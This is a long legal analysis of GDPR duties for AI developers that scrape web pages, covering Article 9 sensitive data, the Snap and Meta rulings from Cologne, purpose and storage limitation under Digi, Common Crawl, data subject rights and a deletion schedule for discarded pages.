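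In September 2026 the regional court in Cologne ruled on a company that had received sensitive data without asking for it (Landgericht Köln, *33 O 120/24*, 2026). DataAgenda's data protection newsletter, *Newsbox Datenschutz* (2026), reported the ruling in its November issue.

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, had sued Snap Group Limited, which provides Snapchat to users in Germany. The app is open to people aged 13 and over and includes My AI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT. Before first use, users saw a notice that My AI could use what they typed to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including advertisements. The court ordered Snap to stop processing personal data from the chatbot for advertising without a legal basis. Each breach could cost the company up to €250,000.

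Snap argued that it did not intend to collect sensitive data, and that users who disclosed such data against its advice had forced the data on the company. According to de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), a post on a German data protection blog, the court found no support for this argument in the wording of Article 9 or in the case law of the Court of Justice. It added that Snap had indirectly admitted processing sensitive data by making the argument. The advice appeared on a subpage that most users would not notice, while the chatbot invited them to ask it all kinds of questions.

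The court therefore required explicit consent even for sensitive data that users share unprompted (Föhlisch, *LG Köln*). Snap had not claimed to have such consent. As of mid-October, the judgment was not yet final (Hesse 2026, *Landgericht Köln*).

The order concerns advertising, so it does not decide whether a company may train a model on the same messages or on scraped pages. Snap also designed the chat window in which people disclosed their problems, whereas a scraper copies what people have published elsewhere. The court's view of intention still carries over, and it is compatible with the EDPB's approach. The Cologne court was deciding whether Article 9 applies at all, while the EDPB accepts that it applies and uses intention to help decide how much a controller must do. Snap would probably have failed the EDPB's conditions, since advice on a subpage does little to prevent collection.

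The Cologne court also held that the ban applies where a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together, so the company cannot rely on the legal bases in Article 6. The Court of Justice had ruled similarly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, holding that if a controller collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items when collecting them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. Read literally, this passage could make all 700,000 pages in the example's raw store unlawful because of a single medical post. The EDPB does not discuss the passage in its guidance on special category data.

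The developer's best answer is that it can separate web pages, because a crawler fetches them one at a time and the developer can drop one without affecting the others. This answer is much stronger if the developer filters pages as they arrive, before storing them together.

### The exception in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed replacing this reasoning by analogy with an explicit rule. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (February 2026) describes a new point (k) in Article 9(2) and a new Article 9(5). They would lift the ban on processing special category data for the development and operation of AI where the controller does not aim to process such data but still processes some residually. The controller would have to apply appropriate measures and safeguards.

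Under the Commission's wording, a developer that found sensitive data in its training, testing or validation datasets would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. This is more lenient than the EDPB's draft, which has no such alternative to deleting sensitive data found in datasets. The developer would also no longer need to resemble a search engine.

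The wording does not clearly cover discarded data. A page that the developer rejected is not in a training, testing or validation dataset, so a developer could argue that the duty to remove sensitive data does not extend to the raw store. If that argument succeeded, data minimisation and storage limitation would still apply to the raw store, but the specific safeguard would not cover the rejected pages, even though the developer has little use for them.

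Several governments maintained formal reservations about the AI provisions while they examined them. In written comments compiled by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology risks undermining the GDPR's neutrality between technologies and fragmenting the law. The objection has some force. As de lege data points out, an employer who receives a job application that mentions an illness has the same problem of unwanted data, but the exception would help only if the employer was developing or operating AI. Supporters can reply that an employer, unlike a scraper, deals with one applicant at a time and can ask for consent.

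Governments appear to have kept some route for training on sensitive data in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, since White reported safeguards that would permit it. This does not establish whether the permission is still limited to data collected by accident. Without that limit, a developer could deliberately scrape patient forums and rely on the safeguards afterwards. Until the law changes, developers have only the existing exceptions and the EDPB's draft reading of *GC and Others*.

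### A post from a health forum

Suppose one of the 550,000 pages that the developer in the example stored and then discarded is a post from a forum for people with Crohn's disease, a chronic gut illness. The writer describes her symptoms, and she is identifiable because she uses the same username alongside her real name on another site. The developer's quality filter rejected the post because it was short and full of typing errors.

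The post is health data. If anyone can read the forum without an account, the developer could argue that the author manifestly made the information public. The argument is weaker if she relied on her username to stay anonymous, and it fails for her son, whose symptoms she also mentions.

If no exception applies, the developer has to turn to the EDPB's conditions for residual data. A patient forum contains health data by its nature, so the developer could have foreseen this and excluded the site. Data counts as residual only if it is collected despite such measures. A developer that did not exclude the forum from its collection criteria therefore cannot call the data residual, even if it had no interest in users' health.

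The result could be different if the developer had excluded health sites and the same woman had mentioned her illness on a gardening forum. The developer would then have a good case that the collection was incidental and hard to foresee, but it would still have to delete the post once it identified it as health data. The quality filter did not recognise the post as medical, so the developer could say that it never identified the data. That defence would weaken over time, because the EDPB expects regular checks, and a developer that never looks for health data cannot show that its measures work.

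The developer has no use for the post, so it can delete the post without checking its contents. Suppose one in a thousand of the 550,000 discarded pages, or 550 pages, contains health details. A detector with 95% recall would find about 522 of them and leave about 28 in the raw store. Deleting all the discarded pages would leave none, without a scan. The developer needs the detector only if it wants to keep the discarded pages for a later model.

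## Reusing and keeping discarded data

A developer that wants to keep discarded pages for a later model needs a lawful purpose for keeping them, even if it collected them lawfully. Purpose limitation restricts how it may use the pages, and storage limitation restricts how long it may keep them.

### How specific a training purpose must be

The leading judgment on purpose limitation and storage limitation is the CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). A controller must identify its purpose by the time it collects the data, state that purpose clearly, and have a legal basis for processing the data for that purpose.

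A developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it, but in its 2024 opinion on AI models the EDPB still tells authorities to expect "a certain degree of detail". A developer might describe the type of model and its expected functions, as well as the commercial or scientific objective that the scraping guidelines recommend stating. The EDPB considers that some context for deployment should already be clear, even if the developer has not settled the final uses.

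"Developing AI" would fail that test, but "developing a general-purpose text model in German and English that answers questions and drafts documents, for sale to businesses" would probably pass, even though it leaves many uses open.

The wording of the stated purpose also determines what the developer may do with its discarded pages. If the purpose is broad, training a second model might count as part of the original project, but an authority could reject the purpose as too vague. A narrow purpose is less likely to be rejected for vagueness, but the developer must then justify each new use separately.

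A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by stating foreseeable side uses before it scrapes. The EDPB accepts that a purpose can include processing personal data to avoid bias and errors, provided the developer clearly identifies this in the purpose and needs personal data for it. A developer that expects to test its filters on rejected pages should therefore say so in advance.

### The test database in *Digi*

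Digi is one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. In April 2018, after a server fault, it created a test database, copied into it the personal data of about a third of its private customers, and then left the copy in place.

On 23 September 2019, an ethical hacker told Digi that he had accessed personal data on about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the weakness was in the content management system of Digi's website. Digi fixed the fault, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the test database and notified the Hungarian data protection authority.

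The authority found that Digi had breached purpose limitation and storage limitation by keeping the copy for nearly 18 months after it stopped serving any purpose. It fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000) and ordered it to review all its databases. Digi challenged the decision in the Budapest High Court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the two principles.

The CJEU held that, under the purpose limitation principle, copying data into a new database is "further processing", as is anything else a controller does with data after collecting it. The controller has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one only if they differ. Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts, and copied it to run tests and correct errors. The court found a specific link between these purposes, because errors in the customer database could harm the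 service that customers were paying for. Customers would also expect their provider to fix such errors. The copying could therefore be compatible, subject to the Budapest court's checks on the facts.

A developer that filters its stored raw data to select pages for the model it originally described is also doing further processing. This processing does not need to pass a compatibility test, because its purpose has not changed.

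### The compatibility test, factor by factor

Article 6(4) of the GDPR applies when a controller wants to use data for a different purpose without consent or a specific law that permits it. It lists five factors, and a controller may need to consider others. The CJEU reads them as requiring a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new processing, which must also stay within people's legitimate expectations. For a discarded web page, they work out as follows:

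- *The link between the purposes.* Improving the filter that rejected the page is closely linked to building the model. Selling the page to an advertising company is not.
- *The context of collection, especially the relationship with the person.* Digi's customers had a contract with it, whereas the author of a scraped page usually has no relationship with the developer. The EDPB considers that people can expect training if they post on an open platform that warns them about scraping, but not if the platform forbids and blocks it. It adds that nobody can be assumed to expect every purpose.
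- *The nature of the data.* Special category data and criminal records weigh against reuse. Discarded pages can be worse than the training set in this respect, because safety and privacy filters collect exactly this material among the rejects.
- *The consequences for people.* A one-off test that produces an error rate affects the author of a page very little. Publishing the page again could affect them for years.
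- *Safeguards.* Article 6(4) mentions encryption and pseudonymisation. Access limits and a deletion date would also help.

The GDPR does not say how to weigh these factors, and a controller can fail on one and still pass overall. But a controller can't use the test to make an unlawful collection lawful, because Recital 50 assumes that it has already met all the requirements for the original processing. If the developer in the running example should never have fetched the 100,000 pages in the wrong language or on the wrong subject, finding a compatible use for them does not make the collection lawful.

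Recital 50 also states that compatible reuse needs no separate legal basis. Some courts are more cautious, and a developer relying on legitimate interest would be wise to reassess whether that basis applies to each new use. Compatibility does not lift the Article 9 ban on processing special category data.

### The research presumption

Article 5(1)(b) treats reuse for scientific or historical research, statistics, or archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose, so the developer need not pass the five-factor test. For such reuse, Article 89 requires safeguards that ensure data minimisation. If researchers can reach their goal with data that does not identify anyone, they must use such data.

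Recital 159 defines research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development, so a company laboratory can qualify. For example, a team studying whether quality filters reject regional dialects too often would have a good case for using the rejected pages. A product team that adds the same pages to the next commercial model would have a much weaker case, even if it also published a paper.

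A developer might instead describe training as statistics, since a model learns patterns from many records, but would need to show that the particular model does not reveal information about people. Under Recital 162, statistical processing should produce aggregate results rather than personal data, and the EDPB warns that a model's parameters can retain information about people that others may later be able to extract.

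The GDPR also allows longer storage, but only for data that the controller will process "solely" for research, statistics or archiving. A raw store that researchers share with the product team does not qualify. The developer could copy a limited research sample into a separate store and apply its ordinary deletion rules to the rest.

### Common second uses

No court has ruled on the following uses of discarded pages, so the last column is a judgement based on the factors above.

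| Second use | Main point in favour | Main point against | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a better filter | Close link to the original project | Rejects may be sensitive | Compatible for a limited, masked sample |
| Safety testing | Similar to the error correction in *Digi* | Testers may need to read the pages | Compatible while the tests last |
| A later model | Similar technical purpose | People's data enters another model, perhaps years later | Doubtful without a definite plan |
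| Sale or public release | Possible value to researchers | The developer loses control of the copies | Usually incompatible |

A filter learns from examples of what it should reject, so a developer has a reason to use rejected pages. The developer rarely needs all of them and can usually mask names without harming a filter that judges writing quality. A filter that detects medical details is harder to train because it needs examples containing such details, but the EDPB expects developers to delete special category data from their datasets once they identify it. Synthetic medical posts would avoid the conflict but would be less realistic.

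Safety testers can use discarded pages as a control group when checking whether a model has memorised its training data. They compare its behaviour on pages used in training and on similar pages that were not. This use is closely linked to the original purpose, but the comparison with *Digi* is imperfect because Digi's tests benefited the customers whose data it used. Some tests for bias rely on the exception for sensitive data in Article 10 of the AI Act. According to Lawgent's summary of his essay, Douwe Korff criticises Article 10's exceptions for weakening purpose limitation where people need it most.

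The case for keeping discarded data for a later model depends on how definite the plan is. For legitimate interest, the EDPB requires an interest that is "real and present, not speculative". A developer that has approved a second model, described it and set a start date can meet that condition. One that keeps 550,000 rejected pages because a future model might use them probably cannot. The EDPB also notes that long storage makes it harder to keep personal data accurate. For example, a forum post may describe a job, marriage or opinion that its author no longer has.

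Selling or releasing the data has the most serious consequences, because the developer cannot delete the copies others have downloaded or limit what they do with them. A release for research could rely on the research presumption, but if anyone can download the files, the developer can hardly guarantee the safeguards that Article 89 requires. The developer could instead publish figures on what it rejected and why, which would give researchers much of the benefit.

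### Service data that becomes training data

Companies also train models on data they first collected to run a service. Their relationship with their users can help or harm their case for reusing the data.

On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to issue an urgent ban on Meta's plan to train AI models on content that adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. A consumer organisation had asked for the ban, and training was due to start four days later. The court ranks above the one that later ruled against Snap. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the court's reasons an important reference for any company that wants to train AI on user or customer data.

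The court did not decide whether training was compatible with running a social network. Meta relied on legitimate interest rather than Article 6(4), which the court did not consider a legal basis in itself. Purpose limitation was also not central to the claim. But the court considered what users could expect, which also matters under the compatibility test.

Meta announced on 10 June 2024 that it would start training on 26 June, but then postponed the plan. The court held that users could reasonably expect Meta to train on anything they posted from 26 June 2024, but it could not find such an expectation for older posts. Users might expect Meta to use their data for general product improvements, but training an AI model went far beyond that. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had told the court that improving an existing service differs fundamentally from developing a standalone model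 that anyone can use.

Meta won on the older posts as well. The court thought users could protect themselves by objecting or making their posts private, and noted that they had about six weeks to do so. People who appeared in other users' posts could not object for themselves, but the court thought the effect on them was fairly small, partly because Meta removed some identifying details before training. Following *GC and Others*, it held that the ban on processing sensitive data about these people would apply only once they asked Meta to remove the data. Under the EDPB's later, stricter draft, developers are also expected to filter and delete such data without a request.

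Scrapers can draw little support from the ruling. Meta could notify users in its apps and by email and give them a form for objecting, but a scraper has no such contact with the people whose pages it copies. The court remarked that scraping would interfere with people's rights considerably more, because Meta's protective measures would not apply to it.

The ruling was also provisional, and Meta only had to show that its account was more likely than not to be true. heise online's *Urgent decision* reported that the judgment was final but the parties could still bring full proceedings. The Hamburg commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, dropped his own emergency proceedings after the ruling. He told Computer Weekly that he still thought the training should stop and that he expected the CJEU to decide the matter eventually.

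Private messages are a clearer case. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls training on them a "serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" that does not comply with the GDPR. The companies that planned such training have promised the regulator that they will not do it.

The regulator did not say which article the plan would have breached, but the compatibility factors weigh against it. A user who connects an email account to an agent wants help with email. People who write to that user may have no relationship with the company, and their messages may contain almost anything, including health data. Several companies also committed not to train on special category data, and talks on that subject continue.

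The Data Protection Commission said it would work to ensure that the companies keep these commitments and would take further action where necessary. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they do, because the regulator did not name the companies, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*. The commitments also cover training but not storage, and a company that no longer plans to train on messages must still justify every copy its agents leave on its servers.

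### When a lawful copy becomes unlawful

In *Digi*, the CJEU held that the principles in Article 5 apply cumulatively, so a controller that may lawfully reuse data can still breach the storage limitation principle by keeping it too long. The controller must be able to demonstrate that it keeps the data only for as long as the original or the further purpose requires. Processing that was lawful at first can therefore become unlawful over time, and the controller must erase the data once it has served its purposes.

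Digi said it had forgotten to delete the test database. The court found this irrelevant to whether Digi had kept the data too long. The storage limitation principle barred Digi from keeping the copy longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors.

A developer that leaves its raw data in storage after selecting its training set is in much the same position as Digi. Even if it had good reasons to collect the data and never actively decided to keep it, neither fact justifies keeping it once selection is complete and no other purpose applies. The developer's case may even be weaker, because Digi still needed its main customer database to serve its subscribers, while no service depends on the rejected pages.

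A new compatible purpose can extend the retention period, but only for the data needed for that purpose. If safety testers want 5,000 discarded pages as a control group, the developer can keep those pages until the tests finish, but the tests do not justify keeping the other 545,000.

### Whether the reasons for keeping a raw store need the personal data

Developers give several reasons for keeping raw data, and they should check whether each reason requires the text of the pages or only a record about them.

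| Reason | Does it need the text of the rejected pages? | What could replace the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the training set | No | The selected pages, with the code and settings |
| Reproducing the selection | Yes, for an exact rerun | Filter scores and a retained sample |
| Filtering again with better tools | Yes | Fetching the pages again, where they still exist |
| Audit | Rarely | Sources, dates, filter versions and counts |
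| Documentation under the AI Act | No | A description of the data and how the developer filtered it |
| Litigation | Sometimes | Only the pages relevant to the dispute |

Reproducibility is a good reason to keep the 550,000 rejected pages until the developer has checked its filters, but a poor one after it has released the model. The developer can rebuild the training set from a copy of the 150,000 selected pages. It needs the rejected pages only to rerun the selection, for instance after finding an error in a filter.

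Filtering again is the only common reason for keeping discarded pages that requires the text of most of them. It is part of the original purpose while the developer is still choosing its training set. After that, it has the same problem as keeping the pages for a later model. People who have deleted their pages are among the most likely to object to the developer keeping copies, though the developer may argue that it can't fetch those pages again.

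Auditors mostly need to know what the developer did. When a developer claims that its model is anonymous, the EDPB would like authorities to check documents such as risk assessments, the protective measures for each source, source addresses and test reports. It does not list a full copy of the scraped data among them. The EDPB's scraping guidelines recommend recording when the developer scraped the data, and describe a searchable public list of page addresses and collection dates as good practice.

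Such a list is smaller and less revealing than the raw data, but addresses can contain usernames, so the list needs its own deletion date. Page fingerprints are safer than addresses because nobody can read a page from its fingerprint, though someone who already has the page could use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer had collected it.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected and filtered it, and to publish a summary of the training content. A developer can meet both duties with descriptions and figures. For high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring and credit scoring, authorities will also be able to request access to training, validation and testing datasets. These datasets don't include rejected pages unless the developer uses them for testing.

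If a publisher claims that a developer copied its articles, the developer may need to keep the actual pages it took from that publisher for litigation. Article 17 of the GDPR limits the right to erasure where a controller needs data for legal claims, but the developer should keep only the pages relevant to the dispute. If 3,000 of the rejected pages came from the publisher's site, the developer can move those to a restricted store and delete the rest on schedule. An order from a court outside the EU does not count as a legal obligation under Article 6, which covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so the developer would probably need to rely on legitimate interest to keep the pages.

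### What regulators advise on retention

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. Under Recital 39, controllers should limit storage to a strict minimum and set deadlines for erasure or regular review. Article 14 requires them to tell people the storage period or how they determine it. A developer that scrapes data and uses a public notice instead of contacting people individually must include this information in the notice, so anyone can compare the stated period with what the developer does.

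The EDPB's scraping guidelines do not give a number either. They list shortening the storage period among the measures that can protect people whom a developer does not inform individually. They also count prompt deletion of unnecessary data as mitigation in the balancing test. Under *Digi*, however, such deletion is a duty, so a developer should not expect deleting data it had no right to keep to count in its favour in that test.

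In its general advice on retention, France's CNIL divides the life of data into active use, intermediate archiving with restricted access, and final deletion or permanent archiving. A developer could apply this to a raw store by giving the filtering team access during selection, restricting access afterwards to the few people who handle audits or disputes, and then deleting the pages. Archiving the pages reduces the risk, but it is still storage and needs its own purpose and end date.

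Deleting a page from live storage usually leaves a copy in the backups, which the developer may not be able to edit one page at a time. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies a very similar law, accepts that erased data may remain in backups until the backups are overwritten, as long as the organisation does not use the data for anything else in the meantime. A developer that restores an old backup must delete the expired pages again, or it will recreate the raw store by accident.

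### A schedule for the 550,000 discarded pages

Suppose the developer in the example finishes choosing its training set 90 days after storing the pages and finishes testing its filters after 270 days. It overwrites each backup after 30 days. These periods are illustrative, and a developer would have to justify its own.

| Discarded pages | Number | Why the developer still needs the text | Deleted from live storage | Gone from backups |
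|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 250,000 | To confirm the match | Day 7 | Day 37 |
| Wrong language or subject | 100,000 | To check the filter for errors | Day 7 | Day 37 |
| Poor text, most pages | 195,000 | To filter again during selection | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| Poor text, sample with names masked | 5,000 | To train and test the filter | Day 270 | Day 300 |

The developer deletes almost two thirds of the pages from live storage in the first week. If a page-day is one page held for one day, the schedule adds up to about 38 million page-days, including backups. If the developer kept all 550,000 pages for 18 months, as Digi did with its test database, the total would be about 314 million. Backups account for 16.5 million of the 38 million, so the developer could reduce the total further by overwriting them more often.

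Early deletion also reduces how much accidentally collected health data the developer keeps. Of the 550 discarded pages assumed earlier to contain health details, about 200 remain after day 7. If the developer also ran a detector with 95% recall in the first week, about ten would remain until day 90, or until day 270 if they were in the sample.

After deleting the text, the developer keeps a table showing, for each site, how many pages it fetched, when, and how many it rejected for each reason. The table gives auditors most of what they need and shows the developer which sites to leave out next time. Small personal sites should go into a combined row, because a site's name may be its owner's name, and listing it would carry the same risk as a log of rejected pages.

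Each deadline should apply automatically, and anyone who wants to extend one should have to record which pages they need, for what purpose and until when. If the developer approves a second model on day 60, it has until day 90 to decide whether reusing the poor-text pages passes the compatibility test. If it has not decided by then, it deletes them.

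## Who is responsible for discarded data, and what people can ask for

The deletion schedule above is designed for a single developer that scrapes, filters and trains. Several organisations often share that work, and each may hold its own copy of the rejected pages. The controller of each copy must respond when someone named on those pages asks about their data.

### When one organisation scrapes and another trains

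In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB describes three ways of dividing the work. It wants organisations to judge their roles by who actually makes the decisions, even if their contract assigns the roles differently.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who answers for the rejected pages |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and processor | The developer tells a scraping firm which sources and categories of data to collect | The developer, including for copies on the firm's servers |
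| Separate controllers | A supplier builds a dataset on its own initiative and the developer reuses it | Each for its own copy |
| Joint controllers | Both plan the scraping and the model together | Both |

If the scraping firm is a processor, the developer can be responsible for pages it has never seen. Suppose the developer in the example hires a firm to scrape and filter pages on its instructions, and the firm delivers only the 150,000 that passed. The developer is still the controller for the other 550,000 on the firm's servers. Article 28 of the GDPR requires the firm to delete or return the data when the work ends, whichever the developer chooses, so the developer should ask for proof of deletion. If the firm keeps the rejected pages to build a dataset for another client, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes the controller for that use.

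In the EDPB's example of joint control, two organisations decide together to develop a model and agree on the collection criteria, then one scrapes the data and the other trains the model. Article 26 lets people bring their requests to either organisation. The company that trained the model therefore cannot refuse to handle a request on the grounds that its partner discarded the scraped page.

A developer that takes a ready-made dataset is usually a separate controller from the organisation that supplied it. The CNIL gives the example of a public body that publishes property data, which a company then uses to train a system that predicts the property market. The public body is responsible for publishing the data, and the company is responsible for reusing it.

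### Records that come from Common Crawl

Many developers start from the web archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that adds several billion pages a month. Its snapshots supplied the image dataset that Hong and colleagues audited. Developers filter the archive in their own ways, which has produced more than 50 training datasets, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

Common Crawl chooses what to crawl, so a developer that downloads its files is normally a separate controller. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023, but a donation does not make the donor a joint controller unless the donor also helps decide what to collect or why. Common Crawl's executive director denies that any donor has such control. Companies could be joint controllers for the training datasets that Common Crawl has helped them assemble, depending on who set the filtering rules.

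A developer is responsible for every record it downloads, even those it soon discards, because downloading is collection. It also has to check what it downloads. The French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts in *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) that a developer need not audit a public dataset against every rule, and that minor faults in how it was built do not automatically make reuse unlawful. But the developer may not use a manifestly unlawful dataset, such as one made from a data leak. It should check that the dataset's description names the source, and look more closely if the data includes health details or political opinions. These duties apply even if the supplier is outside the reach of EU law.

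Deleting a discarded record ends the developer's responsibility for storing it, but the supplier's copy remains. People may find it hard to get that copy removed. Common Crawl, for example, is an American foundation, and the GDPR may not cover its archive. The EDPB's guidelines do not settle this, because they do not address the role of data brokers that scrape only to supply others. Common Crawl's *Privacy Policy* (2023) covers visitors to its own website and does not mention people whose details appear in crawled pages.

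Technical limits can also hinder removal. Skrenta (2025) explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the web addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. According to PPC Land's account of an investigation by The Atlantic, no content file in the archive appears to have changed since 2016, although Common Crawl had told publishers that removal was 50%, 70% or 80% complete.

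Common Crawl denies misleading anyone, and the dispute continues. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that a trade body for American publishers sent Common Crawl a legal demand in June to stop scraping its members' protected content and remove what it already held. These are copyright complaints, but the file format would cause the same problem for a private person who wanted a page about their divorce removed. So even if one developer agrees to delete its copy, another can download the same page from the archive.

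### Telling people about the collection

Article 14 of the GDPR requires a controller that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned to inform that person. CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026) gives the controller at most one month after obtaining the data to do so. If informing people individually is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, Article 14(5)(b) lets the controller publish a notice instead.

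The EDPB does not want commercial developers to rely on this exception routinely. They should weigh the effort of contacting people against the effect on them of not knowing, looking at the dataset as a whole. The number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards all count. Two examples in the guidelines show how the factors work:

- For the 20-year-old forum and social media posts described earlier, the developer publishes a notice and also takes protective measures, such as excluding pages that identify people directly.
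- In the other example, a developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with full names, email addresses and participant numbers. It can contact them all, so it should inform each one.

The exception therefore covers most of an untargeted scrape but not necessarily all of it. A developer that finds a small membership list with recent email addresses in its raw store cannot assume that the size of the whole scrape excuses it from writing to those members. Separating out the people it could easily notify would be closer to the purpose of the rule, although the EDPB's instruction to assess the dataset as a whole gives the developer an argument against having to do so.

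Filtering does not change whom the developer should inform. If the developer rejected the posts of 4,200 members of the closed group and trained on those of the other 800, it collected data about all 5,000. The CNIL evidently considers collection worth disclosing even when the data is not kept, since one of its sample notices states that the developer processed images and pseudonyms during collection and did not keep them. This suggests that deleting the rejected posts within a week does not remove the duty, even though the developer would hold none of them by the end of the month. Publishing the notice before the crawl starts avoids the question.

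The EDPB and the CNIL differ on how much a public notice must reveal about sources. The EDPB wants the list to be as complete as possible, and wants the notice to state which types of source are omitted and why. Where there are many sources, the CNIL generally accepts categories of site or a few typical names. "Discussion forums on health" would satisfy the CNIL, but someone who posted on a health forum could not tell from it whether that forum was used. A developer that kept a list of addresses for its own crawler would struggle to explain why it could not provide a complete list of sites.

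For reused datasets, both authorities recommend telling people how to contact the supplier. A developer that uses Common Crawl cannot rely on Common Crawl alone to inform people, because its privacy policy does not describe what any developer is doing with the data of people in the archive.

### Access, erasure and objection

The developer rejected the woman's post about her Crohn's disease but left it in the raw store. Suppose she reads the developer's notice and suspects that the post is there.

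Article 15 entitles a person to know whether a developer is processing her data, and to receive a copy. Because storage is processing, the developer has to search the raw store as well as the training set. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) recommends that the copy include annotations and associated metadata. For a rejected page, these could include a quality score or a label such as "medical" or "toxic". If the label is wrong, Article 16 allows her to have it corrected. The developer normally has a month to respond, and can take two more months for complex or numerous requests if it tells her.

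She can then ask for erasure under Article 17, which applies when a controller no longer needs the data, among other cases. The developer decided it did not need her post, so she has a stronger case than someone whose page it trained on. Article 17 also covers unlawful processing. The CNIL gives the example of a person who points out that a dataset contains sensitive data about them without an exception that allows it. If the developer has passed the post to others, Article 19 requires it to tell them about the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL suggests logging downloads of shared datasets and including in the licence a duty to pass on deletions.

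Article 21 gives people a right to object when the developer relies on legitimate interest. They must give reasons specific to their situation, and the developer must then stop processing their data unless it shows compelling grounds that override their interests. It could hardly show such grounds for a badly typed post that failed its quality filter. It might have a better argument for a page it is using to test the filter, though removing one page would rarely affect the test.

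If she plans to sue over the scraping, she can ask the developer to keep her post as evidence instead of deleting it on schedule. Article 18, which fits discarded data well, lets a person require a controller to keep data without otherwise using it if the controller no longer needs the data but the person needs it for a legal claim.

The woman on the forum has to act first to use any of these rights. According to the Irish DPC, LinkedIn members should have received a notification when the company began training on their data, and they could opt out in their settings or through an objection form. A scraper has no settings page where she could opt out.

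### When the developer cannot tell whose data it holds

Article 11 limits some of these rights when a controller has no need to identify people. If the controller can show that it is unable to identify someone, Articles 15 to 20 apply only once that person supplies the details needed to identify them. Article 11 does not list the right to object in Article 21, but Article 12(2) also allows a controller to refuse an objection if it proves it cannot identify the person.

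Under the CNIL's reading of Article 11, a developer need not keep names, faces or training data just to answer requests. If the developer cannot identify someone by itself, that person may supply a username, a picture or the address of a page to make identification possible. The developer can ask for proof only if it has reasonable doubts that the data belongs to them, and may use what they send only to handle the request. The CNIL also recommends that the notice say what information would help.

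The page's address is usually the most useful detail for finding someone's data among raw web pages. The CNIL describes a text dataset that is too large to search easily by keyword. Its developer asks people for addresses and keeps an index of the pages it scraped. With such an index, the woman with Crohn's disease could send a link to her post and the developer could find it in seconds. The developer could also use the page's fingerprint to look for exact copies at other addresses, which a search by address would miss.

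A developer that keeps no index and does not try to search could not honestly claim that it cannot find a person's data. It also has less excuse for failing to find data in discarded pages than in training data, because cleaning may remove addresses and usernames from the training copy but leave them in the raw store.

### Remembering who objected

A crawler that returns to the forum next month will collect the same post again unless the developer keeps a record of the woman's objection. That record usually has to include something that identifies her.

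The EDPB suggests an opt-out list that people can join, even before their data is collected, by giving details that identify them on particular websites. It treats the list as optional, but says it can help a developer pass the balancing test. The CNIL similarly encourages "rejection lists". Direct marketing offers a precedent. The law firm Hunton reports that earlier CNIL guidance requires companies scraping contact details for telephone marketing to skip people on France's Bloctel opt-out register. The web has no standard identifier for people equivalent to a telephone number.

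| What the list stores | What it can block | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Page address | That page, before the crawler fetches it | New posts, and copies elsewhere |
| Username and site | Her posts on that site, if the crawler can recognise them | Other people's posts about her |
| Full name | Pages that mention her, after the crawler has fetched them | Drops pages about everyone who shares the name |

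A developer can reliably avoid collecting a page only if it has the page's web address. To screen for a name, it has to read every page, including those it should exclude, though it can do so in memory. Screening by name gives wider protection but requires a more revealing record. For example, a list of people who objected to the scraping of a Crohn's forum is close to a list of patients.

Storing fingerprints of the identifiers instead of the identifiers themselves reduces the risk. The crawler computes the fingerprint of each address or username it meets and skips any that match. Short identifiers need more care, because a computer testing a billion values per second would try all 10 billion ten-digit telephone numbers in ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into each fingerprint, and storing the key elsewhere, prevents someone who steals only the list from recovering the numbers this way.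 The list is still personal data for the developer, which has the key.

Article 11 doesn't prevent the developer from keeping such a list, because the woman volunteers the information and the developer uses it to respect her objection. Her objection also gives the developer a better reason to keep a fingerprint of her username than it had to keep her post. The developer should keep the entry only while it continues to crawl, and should store it separately from all other data.

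Developers that rely on Common Crawl need their own list of individuals who have objected, since the same page can reappear in every new snapshot. Common Crawl (2025) publishes a registry of legal opt-out requests to alert people who use its data. These requests come from publishers, so a developer that applies the registry will exclude some newspapers but won't be able to identify individuals who objected.

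### When there is nothing left to show

If the developer follows the earlier schedule and deletes a rejected page after 7 days, it will tell a person who asks on day 40 that it holds nothing about them. Deletion protects their data from theft and reuse, but they can no longer see what the developer collected, check whether collecting it was lawful or use it as evidence.

The GDPR mostly favours deletion here. Storage limitation does not permit a company to keep millions of strangers' pages in case a few of them ask, and the CNIL's position on training data should apply even more strongly to rejected data. But if a request arrives before the deadline, as when the woman writes on day 5, the developer should send her a copy of her post before deleting it on day 7. Otherwise the deletion would defeat a right she had already exercised.

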